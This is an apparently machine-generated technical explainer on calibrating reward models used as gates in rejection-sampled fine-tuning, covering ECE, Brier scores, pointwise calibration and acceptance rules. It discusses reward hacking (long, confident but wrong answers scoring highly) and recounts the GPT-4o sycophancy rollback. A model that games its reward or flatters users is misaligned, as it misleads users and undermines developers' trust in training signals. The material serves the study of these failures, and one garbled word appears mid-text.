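# Calibrated reward models as guards in rejection-sampled fine-tuning

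## Reward models, rejection-sampled fine-tuning and over-optimisation

In rejection-sampled fine-tuning, a developer draws many answers from a language model, scores each one, discards those with low scores and trains the model on the rest. For some tasks a program can do the scoring, for example by running unit tests on code. No such program exists for an essay, a summary or a piece of advice, so the score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to give any prompt and answer a single number.

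Used in this way, the reward model guards the training data. If it gives a bad answer a high score, the language model is trained on that answer, so much depends on whether the scores are accurate. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer one answer to another. For example, in cases where it predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer the first answer, they do so about 73% of the time. It is an open question how much protection calibration gives when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring answers.

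### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair marked by an annotator. In *Lecture 2* of his course on training from human feedback, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a prompt about why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more strongly, and the other attributes the colour to "the atmosphere and stuff".

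To turn such choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers the first of two items at the first strength divided by the sum of both. If the strength is written as e^r, where r can be any number, the formula becomes

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

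If two answers score 3 and 2, the gap is 1 and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. A gap of 0 corresponds to an even split, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%.

Training fits the scores to the annotators' choices by minimising the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. If the annotator chose the answer that scores one point higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If the annotator chose the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and the training step moves the two scores towards each other. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the answer. Lambert notes that developers typically go through the comparison data only once, because the model tends to overfit on a second pass.

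This formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt changes no prediction either. A rule such as "keep everything above 2" therefore depends on information that the loss doesn't provide: what a score of 2 means on its own, and whether a 2 on a request for a poem is as good as a 2 on a medical question.

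### One round of rejection-sampled fine-tuning

In his textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in the field. OpenAI's WebGPT, Anthropic's early helpful-and-harmless assistant and Meta's Llama 2 Chat all used some form of it between 2021 and 2023.

1. The developer picks a set of prompts, often the ones from an earlier stage of training, although reusing all of them can cause some overfitting.
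2. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to differ.
3. The reward model scores every answer.
4. A gate, the rule that accepts or rejects a sample according to its score, sorts the answers.
5. The developer trains the language model on the accepted answers with the ordinary supervised loss, which raises the probability of each accepted answer token by token.

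Lambert's worked example has five prompts with four answers each, scored from 0.2 to 0.9. If the gate accepts every answer that scores 0.7 or above, five of the twenty pass, an acceptance rate of 25%. Two of these answer the third prompt. None answer the fifth, whose best answer scores only 0.6, so the model learns nothing about that prompt in this round. Other gates, which keep the best answer to each prompt or a fixed number overall, would build a different training set from the same scores.

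The supervised loss gives every answer that passes the gate the same weight, whether it scored 0.71 or 0.90. It also trains the model to copy the whole answer, including features that the score never measured. *CacheRL*, a 2026 paper on models that call external tools, gives an example of this copying. It used GPT-5 to mark 1,527 sample solutions out of 5 and kept the 673 that got at least 3. The kept solutions averaged 1.5 tool calls each, against 8.1 in the original training data, and training on them alone cut the model's tool-calling rate from 83% to 52%. The gate was not the only cause, since the pool had already been restricted to solutions with five calls or fewer. Mixing the original data back in restored the tool-calling rate and kept the gain in answer quality.

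Lambert suggests a simple way to check whether the scores contribute anything, which is to train a second copy of the model on the same number of randomly picked answers. If the copy trained on high-scoring answers does no better, either the reward model or the pool of samples has no useful signal for those prompts.

### Reinforcement learning and the older statistical method

Like rejection-sampled fine-tuning, reinforcement learning samples answers and scores them, but it also learns from the bad ones. In GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, the trainer samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one answer in four is right, with a reward of +1 for right and −1 for wrong. The right answer then gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the update directly lowers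 the probability of the wrong answers. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning gives wrong answers a weight of zero. Their probability still tends to fall, but only because the accepted answers become more probable and the probabilities must sum to one.

Ignoring the rejected answers does less harm than one might expect, at least in mathematics. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared rejection-sampled fine-tuning, also called RAFT, with GRPO, which learns from rejected answers too. The study used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks before training. RAFT raised the average to 52.3%, GRPO to 56.3%, and a version of RAFT with corrections for stale samples to 56.1%. RAFT learned faster than GRPO at first and then fell behind, which the paper attributes to a rapid loss of variety in the model's answers. *Aletheia*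 (2026), a study of models that judge code, found plain RAFT more fragile. Training on every correct answer scored 51.2, while a cap of five correct answers per prompt scored 67.2, because without the cap the easy prompts dominated the data. Both studies based the reward on checks against known results, so they don't show how these methods behave when the reward is wrong.

The method is named after rejection sampling in statistics, a technique for drawing from a distribution that one cannot sample directly. One samples from an easier distribution and accepts only some of the draws. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) gives the textbook rule, in which a draw y is accepted with probability Q(y) / (M · P(y)), where Q is the target distribution, P is the distribution that supplies the draws, and M is a constant large enough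 to keep the ratio at or below 1. The accepted draws then follow Q exactly.

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) accepts an answer with reward r with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward and a smaller α makes selection stricter. With α = 1, an answer one point below the maximum passes 37% of the time and an answer three points below passes 5% of the time. With α = 0.1, an answer one point below passes about once in 22,000 tries. Because acceptance can become this rare, practitioners keep a fixed share of the samples instead.

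The gate used in fine-tuning is named after classical rejection sampling but lacks most of its theory. It accepts answers by a fixed cut-off rather than at random, so the accepted answers follow the model's own distribution, restricted to those that passed. The two procedures largely agree when an answer can only be right or wrong, but they differ when a reward model gives a graded score, and the statistical guarantee of rejection sampling then does not carry over.

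### Who uses it now

Developers' reports from the past year or so often describe the method, with several kinds of scorer. The clearest large-scale case with reward models is *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Zhipu first trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, then sampled from them to collect millions of training examples for a single model. One filter removed repetitive or truncated samples, another checked answers that have an objective solution, and a third checked that tool calls were valid and ended where they should. A set of reward models filtered answers to subjective questions. *Helios* (2025), a report on a model for the energy sector, follows the basic recipe most closely. It trains a reward model on pairs, ranks candidate answers by score and fine-tunes on the top few.

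When a program can check the result, developers prefer it to a reward model. *Marathoner* (2026) kept 40,820 agent runs that had passed every unit test for their task and used them to train a smaller model than the one that produced them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) drew four answers per query, filtered them partly by a threshold on a verifiable reward, and kept about a million examples. Some pipelines use both a reward model and a программatic check. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a reward model that works from written criteria picks the most promising of several candidate actions at each step of a programming task, but the finished run enters the training data only if it passes a final check.

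That last design limits the harm a mistaken score can do. Subjective questions usually have no final check, so the reward model's errors go into the data unless another filter catches them.

### Proxy reward, true reward and over-optimisation

The true reward is the quality a developer actually wants, such as the verdict of a careful and well-informed person. Measuring it on millions of samples is too expensive, so developers select samples by the reward model's score, which is called the proxy reward. Studying the gap between the two is expensive for the same reason, so researchers often use a large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. In the best-known set-up, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons, then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

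A hack is an answer with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. One sampled answer is "about 70 °C", which is right. Another explains air pressure over four paragraphs and confidently concludes that the figure is 85 °C. If the annotators tended to favour longer and more confident answers, perhaps because they had no time to check the facts, the reward model may well score the second answer higher. That answer then passes the gate, and training on it makes the language model a little more likely to write long, confident and wrong answers. Length is the classic case, according to Lambert in *Lecture 9* of the same course, because average users do prefer longer answers and length is the easiest feature for training to increase.

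Over-optimisation occurs when selection or training on the proxy goes so far that the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. At first both rise, because the proxy partly tracks quality. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model also gets high scores from the reward model on new prompts, so holding back more test data will not reveal the problem if the same reward model scores it.

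Researchers usually measure how much a model has changed by its KL divergence from the original. To estimate this for a given prompt, they sample answers from the new model, divide each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new model concentrates on answers that used to be rare. If a quarter of the answers to a prompt pass a gate with a cut-off, each accepted answer is four times as probable among the accepted answers as it was before, and the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If one in a hundred passes, the divergence is about 4.6 nats. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the reward. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning has no such penalty, so how far the model moves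 depends mainly on how strict the gate is and how long and how often the developer trains.

A reward model was also the weak point in a well-documented failure outside the laboratory, though the training method was reinforcement learning. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything its users told it, and the company rolled it back three days later. According to Lambert's account of OpenAI's post-mortem, the training had included a reward model built on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this signal had outweighed the others. The new version did well on benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers said it felt off, but no evaluation in place at launch tracked sycophancy.

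A calibrated reward model's scores are accurate on average over the answers on which calibration was measured. A guard, however, passes only the highest-scoring answers, where a high score can reflect either real quality or a large error in the answer's favour. Fine-tuning on those answers then changes what the model produces next. A calibrated guard might still prevent over-optimisation if its scores remain accurate in that upper range and on the new answers. It might instead only delay over-optimisation until selection is stricter, or shift it to faults, such as a wrong boiling point, that neither the reward model nor the annotators whose judgements it was trained on could detect.

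## How the calibration of a reward model is measured

Before developers use a reward model's scores as a guard, they need to know what the scores mean. They usually check this by comparing the probabilities that the scores imply with the choices people have already made between pairs of answers.

A reward model has pairwise calibration if, among all the pairs in which it predicts with probability q that people will prefer answer y to answer y′, they do prefer y in a share q:

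P(y preferred to y′ | predicted probability = q) = q, for every q between 0 and 1.

Measures of calibration work on groups of pairs because a single comparison can't confirm or refute a prediction of 73%, but a thousand comparisons with that prediction can.

### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

Predicted probabilities rarely repeat, so researchers sort them into bins and compare averages within each bin. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the answer with the higher score is the predicted winner, and the reward model gives it a probability between 50% and 100%. The invented figures below show the pairs sorted by that probability.

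| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | People preferred the predicted winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 400 | 55% | 54% | 1 point |
| 60–75% | 300 | 68% | 64% | 4 points |
| 75–90% | 200 | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

A reliability diagram plots these averages, with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. If the reward model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here they lie below it, so the model is overconfident, and the distance grows with the prediction. An underconfident model's points would lie above the diagonal.

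The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap over the bins, weighted by the number of pairs in each:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |observed_m − predicted_m|,

where bin m holds n_m of the n pairs. For the table, this gives 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.047, so the predictions are off by almost five percentage points on average. An average like this can hide a large error in a small bin. The most confident predictions in the table are off by 15 points, yet they add slightly less to the total than the 200 pairs in the bin below, which are off by 8.

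ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. If half the predictions in a bin are ten points too high and the other half ten points too low, the errors cancel and the bin shows no error. Very small bins overstate the error, because chance alone produces a gap. With 100 pairs in a bin and a true preference rate of 70%, the observed share will typically miss 70% by nearly 4 points. A perfectly calibrated reward model tested on ten such bins would show an ECE of almost 0.04.

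The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if people preferred the predicted winner and 0 if they didn't. A prediction of 90% adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. For a group of pairs that all have the prediction p, and in which people prefer the predicted winner in a share f of cases, the average works out as

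(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The term (p − f)² measures miscalibration. The term f(1 − f) measures how unpredictable the outcome remains within the group, and it is small only if the reward model has separated the clear cases from the close ones. If every prediction in the table equals its bin's average, the Brier score is 0.227, of which miscalibration accounts for only 0.004. A reward model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. This useless model would therefore rank above the one in the table by ECE, but correctly rank below it by Brier score.

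### When the preferred answer always comes first

Preference datasets usually store each pair as a chosen answer followed by a rejected one, and the training loss uses them in that order. Keeping this order when measuring calibration makes the result meaningless. Each prediction is then the probability that the chosen answer wins, which it always does by definition. The observed share of wins is therefore 100% in every bin, whatever the reward model predicted.

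If a reward model gives its predicted winner a probability of 73% in each of 100 pairs, and people agree with it in exactly 73 of them, it is perfectly calibrated on these pairs. But if the chosen answer is always listed first, the data consist of 73 predictions of 73% and 27 predictions of 27%, all with the outcome 1. The ECE is then 0.73 × 0.27 + 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.39. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes this problem and notes that only a perfect predictor could reach an ECE of zero with this ordering.

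There are two ways to fix the measurement. One is to use the model's confidence in its predicted winner, as in the table above, and count how often people chose that answer. All 100 pairs then have a prediction of 73%, people agree with the model in 73 of them, and the ECE is zero. The other is to symmetrise the test set by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with the outcome 1 when the chosen answer comes first and 0 when it comes second. This gives 100 entries with a prediction of 73%, of which 73 have the outcome 1, and 100 entries with a prediction of 27%, of which 27 have the outcome 1. The ECE is again zero.

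Shen and colleagues point out that both repairs give the same overall ECE. Symmetrising lets the reliability diagram cover the whole range from 0 to 1, although one half mirrors the other and adds no new evidence. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich study of uncertainty in reward models, overconfidence appears in such a diagram as a line that is too flat, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, and underconfidence appears as an S-shaped curve.

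A published ECE is hard to interpret unless the paper reports how it handled the order of the answers. The two repairs also don't prevent a reward model from achieving a low ECE by always predicting 50%. Exactly half the outcomes in a symmetrised test set are 1, so this constant prediction is perfectly calibrated.

### Accuracy against the score gap

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes one of the first calibration studies of reward models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on conversations in which crowdworkers had picked the better of two replies. They normally held out 5% of the data for testing, but held out 35% for the calibration study to get more reliable statistics.

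Researchers plotted how often people preferred the higher-scoring reply against the gap between the two scores. This is a reliability diagram with a different horizontal axis, and the Bradley-Terry formula supplies the reference curve. Reward models trained and tested only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning people agreed with them a little more often than the score gaps implied.

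Bai and colleagues took this as a reason to trust the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, but only for answers like those in the training data and within the range of scores they had studied. A guard uses the upper end of that range, because it accepts only the highest-scoring answers. When Bai and colleagues tested only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They suggested that this happened because good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high scores tend to be close together.

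The last of these reasons would lower accuracy even if the reward model were perfectly calibrated, because a small gap between two scores means the model predicts near-even odds. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. Bai and colleagues still reported that their reward models became less calibrated at higher scores, and they warned that a higher reward does not necessarily mean better performance.

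They also found a few confident mistakes. On a separate set of comparisons designed to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model was right 86% of the time, compared with an average human score of 75%. In each of its three worst errors, it preferred a thorough, well-written but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. In the most extreme case, on how American presidential elections work, it strongly favoured a detailed account with the wrong number of electors over a reply that suggested looking it up. Researchers had written that example by hand, so it was unlike the model-written replies in the training data. It is still the same type of fault as the wrong boiling point on Everest, and three such errors make little difference to an average over a whole test set.

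### Calibration is not discrimination

Calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell a better answer from a worse one, can move in opposite directions. Shen and colleagues showed this in 2024. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of pairs in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the result. They measured calibration on RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, in which each prompt has one better and one worse answer.

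Swapping 30% of the training labels in UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, cut the reward model's ECE by more than half, from 0.183 to 0.086. Its accuracy dropped only slightly. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model kept 93.6% of its peak accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Across all the models and datasets, the share of peak accuracy kept ranged from 78.9% to 95.4%.

A short calculation shows why this can happen. If people prefer an answer with probability p, and a share ε of the labels is swapped at random, the labels favour that answer with probability

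ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With ε = 0.3, a preference of 95% becomes 68% in the labels, and a preference of 60% becomes 54%. The order of the answers does not change, so a reward model that fits the damaged labels can still pick the right winner, but its predictions move towards 50%. This happened to the reward models in the experiment. Their ECE improved because their original predictions were too extreme. If those predictions had been well calibrated, the same treatment would have made them underconfident and raised the ECE.

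Two reward models can also have nearly the same accuracy but differ in calibration. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on a mixture of five preference datasets, either with ordinary training or with a method that reweights the datasets during training. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 72.40% and an ECE of 0.0284, while reweighting gave an accuracy of 72.32% and an ECE of 0.0143. Ordinary training had produced very large score gaps, which made the probabilities too extreme but did little harm to accuracy.

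This study also tested the reward models in rejection-sampled fine-tuning. The researchers drew four answers per prompt from Alpaca, an early 7-billion-parameter assistant, and trained it on the answer the reward model scored highest. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models, preferring the one trained with the better calibrated reward model in 45% of cases and the other in 32%, with ties in the rest. Zeng and colleagues conclude that ECE should be a standard measure of reward models alongside accuracy.

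The result can't show that calibration itself caused the improvement, because picking the best of four answers depends only on their order. Halving every score would change every predicted probability and the ECE, but the same answers would end up in the training data. The two reward models must therefore have ranked some answers differently, even though their accuracy on test pairs was nearly identical. A low ECE may well go together with better rankings among the top answers, but only the rankings determine which answers the model learns from. If a fixed cut-off were used instead, halving the scores would change which answers pass.

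### Calibration with uncertainty bounds

Newer studies also test whether a reward model accurately estimates its own uncertainty. *RewardUQ* compared four estimation methods. Some train several small scoring heads or adapters and measure how far their scores disagree, and others derive a margin of error from a single model. The researchers trained reward models on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They started from either general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or models already trained as reward models on about 26 million pairs. They computed calibration on symmetrised pairs from RewardBench.

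ECE stayed below 0.1 with every method for the two general models that the paper examines most closely, which have 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and it typically did so across the full set of experiments. This is a fairly good result, but the researchers had chosen their training settings partly by requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback data. Reward models that developers choose by accuracy alone could be less well calibrated.

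Each method gives every answer a single score and an interval of plausible scores. Suppose one answer scores 3 and another scores 2, each with a margin of 0.5. The gap could be anything from 0 to 2, so the probability that people prefer the first answer lies between 50% and 88%. *RewardUQ* defines a bound-calibration error, which works like ECE but counts only cases where the observed share falls outside the bounds. This error was below 0.01 for the two models examined closely. Across all settings it typically stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for an ensemble of scoring heads on the 32-billion-parameter general model.

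A low bound-calibration error is easier to achieve than a low ECE, because wide bounds usually contain the observed share. An interval from 0% to 100% would always contain it but give no information about the answers. The paper therefore also measures how often the score intervals of two answers don't overlap, which it treats as a confident prediction, and how often those predictions are right.

Calibration did not simply improve with model size. The smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident in the few cases where they were more certain. Larger models made more confident predictions, but the score that combines accuracy and confidence improved less and less with size, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence. A developer who moves to a larger reward model may therefore gain accuracy but still need to check its most confident predictions.

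### Calibration between whole models

A reward model can also be wrong about everything that a particular language model writes. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, measured this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes give each language model an Elo rating, as in chess. The expected win rate of model O against model R follows from the two ratings:

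P(O) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)).

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. In the conversion Bai and colleagues used, a one-point gap between reward scores corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The researchers used the reward model to score both language models' answers to the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a public test set. They converted each pair of scores into a probability and averaged these to get the win rate that the reward model implies. Their "mismatch degree" is the difference between this win rate and the Elo win rate, P(O), divided by the larger of P(O) and 1 − P(O). If the Elo ratings give model O a 40% chance of winning and the reward model gives it 76%, the mismatch degree is 0.36 / 0.6, or 0.6.

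The average scores of the five reward models in the study agreed well with the Elo ratings overall, but some language models scored far higher than their ratings justified. The clearest case was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 trained with preference optimisation, which uses preference comparisons. Against GPT-4o mini, its mismatch degree ranged from 0.162 to 0.639, depending on the reward model. The researchers chose this pair because it showed the largest mismatch, so these are worst cases. The reward model with the largest mismatch was also the most accurate of the five on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs.

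Zhu and colleagues observed that the overvalued language models had all gone through preference optimisation, and suggest this as a possible cause. If they are right, reward models tend to overrate the kind of model produced by training on their own scores. The evidence is only a correlation, and Arena votes are an imperfect proxy for the true reward, since users may vote for a style they like without checking the facts. Win rates can also agree despite errors on individual answers, because those errors can cancel out over 805 questions.

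### Why pairwise calibration does not justify a threshold

All the measurements so far compare answers to the same prompt, which leaves one property of the scores entirely untested. Take a reward model r and add a constant to every score, with a different constant c(x) for each prompt x:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

The constant cancels between the two scores of a pair, as it does in the training loss, so the accuracy, reliability diagram, ECE and Brier score are unchanged. No test on pairs from the same prompt can distinguish r from r′, however many pairs it includes.

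A gate with a fixed cut-off can treat the two very differently. This invented example has two prompts with three answers each, and the gate accepts scores of at least 2.

| Prompt | Original scores | Accepted | Constant added | New scores | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | 3.0, 2.2, 1.0 | 2 | −1.5 | 1.5, 0.7, −0.5 | 0 |
| Medical question | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | +2 | 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 2 |

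With the original scores, the fine-tuned model learns from two poems and no medical answers, and the new scores reverse this. Yet both reward models predict a 69% probability that people will prefer the best poem to the second-best, and a 73% probability that they will prefer the best medical answer to the second-best. So if one reward model is perfectly calibrated on pairs, the other is too.

The problem affects any gate that compares scores across prompts, such as one that accepts the top quarter of the whole pool. A gate that keeps the best answer to each prompt avoids the problem because it compares scores only within a prompt. However, it accepts an answer for every prompt, even if all the answers are bad.

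A cut-off may still work tolerably well in practice, because a reward model uses the same network for every prompt and so probably gives similar prompts similar constants. But the comparisons don't determine those constants, which can differ between two training runs that fit the data equally well. For this reason, Bai and colleagues had to shift each model's scores to the same average on the test data before they could compare several reward models above a score threshold.

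*RewardUQ* describes a related difficulty with ensembles. Suppose one scoring head gives two answers the scores 3 and 2, and another gives them 13 and 12. Both heads predict that people will prefer the first answer, with the same probability. But their scores for each answer differ by 10, and an ensemble would wrongly count this spread as uncertainty. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

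This penalty makes the heads comparable, but it doesn't make their scores measure quality. If it worked perfectly, the scores of two excellent answers to one prompt would average zero, and so would the scores of two terrible answers to another. A cut-off on those scores would favour answers that beat their rival in the pair, whether or not they were good. The *CHARM* method of comparing whole models doesn't solve the problem either, because it takes the difference between two scores for the same question, and the constant cancels there too.

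### Pointwise calibration and the labels it needs

What a cut-off requires is pointwise calibration, a statement about single answers. Let R be the true reward of an answer and s its score. The reward model is pointwise calibrated if

E[R | score = s] = s, for every s.

If people judge each answer only as acceptable or unacceptable, R is 1 or 0, and the condition means that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are acceptable. An ordinary reward model's scores can be any number, so they must first be converted to a scale from 0 to 1, as most methods of correcting miscalibration do. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt then changes the calibration error. For example, if the scores for medical questions rise by 0.2 and the answers stay the same, the share of acceptable answers at each score changes.

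Measuring this requires labels for individual answers rather than comparisons, because the winner of a pair may be the better of two bad answers. The judges have to apply a fixed standard to each answer, such as a yes-or-no decision or a rating from 1 to 5 with a description of each level. The researcher can then bin the answers by score and compute the ECE or Brier score as before, with "acceptable" in place of "preferred". For a guard, the answers should come from the model whose output the guard will filter, and they should respond to the prompts that model will face in training.

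Most of those labels should also be for answers near and above the cut-off. Suppose 1% of answers pass and 80% of those are acceptable. If the judges label 5,000 answers at random, only about 50 will be above the cut-off, so the estimate of 80% will have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. If they instead label 400 answers drawn from above the cut-off, the standard error is 2 points, with less than a tenth as many labels.

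A reward model can also be perfectly calibrated pointwise and still be useless. If 60% of all answers are acceptable and the model gives every answer a score of 0.6, it is pointwise calibrated, but any gate built on it accepts everything or nothing. A researcher therefore needs to measure discrimination here as well.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to build absolute quality into the reward model during training because, according to the paper, ordinary Bradley-Terry scores make it hard to set a reliable acceptance threshold. The reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, taken from the language model's probabilities for the digits. The probability that people prefer one answer to another is the probability that a rating drawn for the first is higher than a rating drawn for the second.

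This design still learns mainly which answer is better when it is trained on comparisons alone. The researchers therefore labelled answers "bad", "normal" or "good", and trained the model to move its ratings towards 1 to 3 for bad answers, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 7 to 9 for good ones. The training data can also include ordinary comparisons without these labels, which keeps the cost of labelling down.

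They measured ECE on RewardBench by quality level, against labels that GPT-4o and human checkers had verified. This measure is closer to pointwise than to pairwise calibration, so the figures aren't comparable with those from *RewardUQ*. The underlying 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an ECE of 26.7%. Training on comparisons with the nine ratings lowered it to 10.6%, and adding the quality labels lowered it to 5.2%. Accuracy on the same test rose from 69.6% to 81.0% and then to 90.9%.

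In the paper's main results, which use RewardBench's standard scoring by pairs, the quality labels instead lowered accuracy slightly, from 91.3% to 88.9%. The accuracies in the calibration test presumably refer to quality levels, although the paper doesn't specify this. If so, the labels made the ratings much better as absolute measures but slightly worse at picking the better answer in a pair on this benchmark. On a benchmark with checkable answers, the labels raised pairwise accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3%. A developer most needs a reward model as a guard on less checkable tasks, and the researchers suspect that their labels, which an AI system assigned and people only lightly corrected, were noisier on those tasks.

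In a further test, experts selected 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers. The reward model trained with quality labels rated most of the good ones 7 to 9 and most of the bad ones 1 to 3, a much wider separation than without the labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* presents this as evidence that the ratings reflect absolute quality. The test left out borderline answers and wrong answers that look good, which a cut-off is most likely to misclassify.

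## Rules for accepting samples

A fixed cut-off on the reward score is one way to choose which samples to train on. Other rules compare answers to the same prompt, or accept answers at random with a probability that rises with the score, so they depend on different properties of the reward model. The choice of rule also determines how much one round of training can change the fine-tuned model.

### Five gates on the same scores

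Suppose a model writes six answers to a request for a thank-you note and six to a question about inheritance tax. A reward model scores them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Prompt | Scores |
|---|---|
| Thank-you note | 3.0, 2.6, 2.1, 1.7, 0.9, 0.2 |
| Tax question | 1.6, 1.1, 0.4, −0.2, −0.7, −1.5 |

Five common gates turn these scores into five different training sets.

| Gate | Procedure | Notes accepted | Tax answers accepted |
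|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, with n = 6 | Keep the highest score for each prompt | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Top third of the pool | Sort all twelve answers together and keep four | 3.0, 2.6, 2.1, 1.7 | none |
| Fixed threshold | Keep every score of 1.5 or more | 3.0, 2.6, 2.1, 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Top third per prompt | Sort the answers to each prompt and keep two | 3.0, 2.6 | 1.6, 1.1 |
| Random acceptance, with β = 1 | Keep each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β) | 2.5 on average | 2.2 on average |

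Depending on the gate, the tax question supplies anything from none of the training data to half of it.

In random acceptance, r is the answer's score and r_max is the highest score for that prompt. If the developer instead uses one r_max of 3.0 for both prompts, the expected number of accepted tax answers falls from 2.2 to 0.5.

If every tax score were 2 points higher, four tax answers would pass the fixed threshold and two would enter the top third of the pool. No pairwise test could detect this shift. The other three rules would be unaffected, provided that random acceptance uses a separate r_max for each prompt. Of those three, only random acceptance depends on the size of the score gaps.

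Random acceptance is therefore the only gate in the table that directly uses pairwise calibration. With β = 1, the ratio of two answers' acceptance probabilities is e^(r − r′), which equals the Bradley-Terry odds that people prefer the first answer to the second. An answer that scores one point higher is 2.7 times as likely to pass, and the reward model predicts that people will prefer it by the same ratio, 73 to 27. If the reward model is overconfident and its score gaps are twice what they should be, the gate will be too strict by a predictable amount.

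In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this gate. For each prompt, they drew 64 answers from a fine-tuned model and selected eight with β = 0.5. Each accepted answer leaves the pool, and r_max becomes the highest score among the remaining answers. If β is close to zero, the procedure keeps the highest-scoring answers, and if β is very large, it accepts everything.

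Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of trust in the reward model, to be set low if the model is accurate and robust and higher otherwise. They chose its value using validation results. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in 73% of summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs, which is a reason for limited trust. The method did better than two established ways of training on preference pairs in human ratings and other evaluations. But it also trained on pairs made from the accepted answers, so the result doesn't show how well random acceptance works with the ordinary supervised loss.

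### Vetoing and ranking

A fixed threshold uses the score only to reject answers. Best-of-n also uses it to rank them, so even a tiny difference in score decides which one the model learns from.

This matters when the pool contains a hack. Suppose the model writes a seventh note, full of flattery, and the reward model wrongly gives it 3.5. Best-of-n would make it the only note in the training set, while a threshold of 1.5 would accept it along with four others. If the same hack scored 1.6, best-of-n would reject it but the threshold would still accept it. A guard that only vetoes is therefore less exposed than best-of-n to errors at the top of the scale, but more exposed to errors just above the cut-off.

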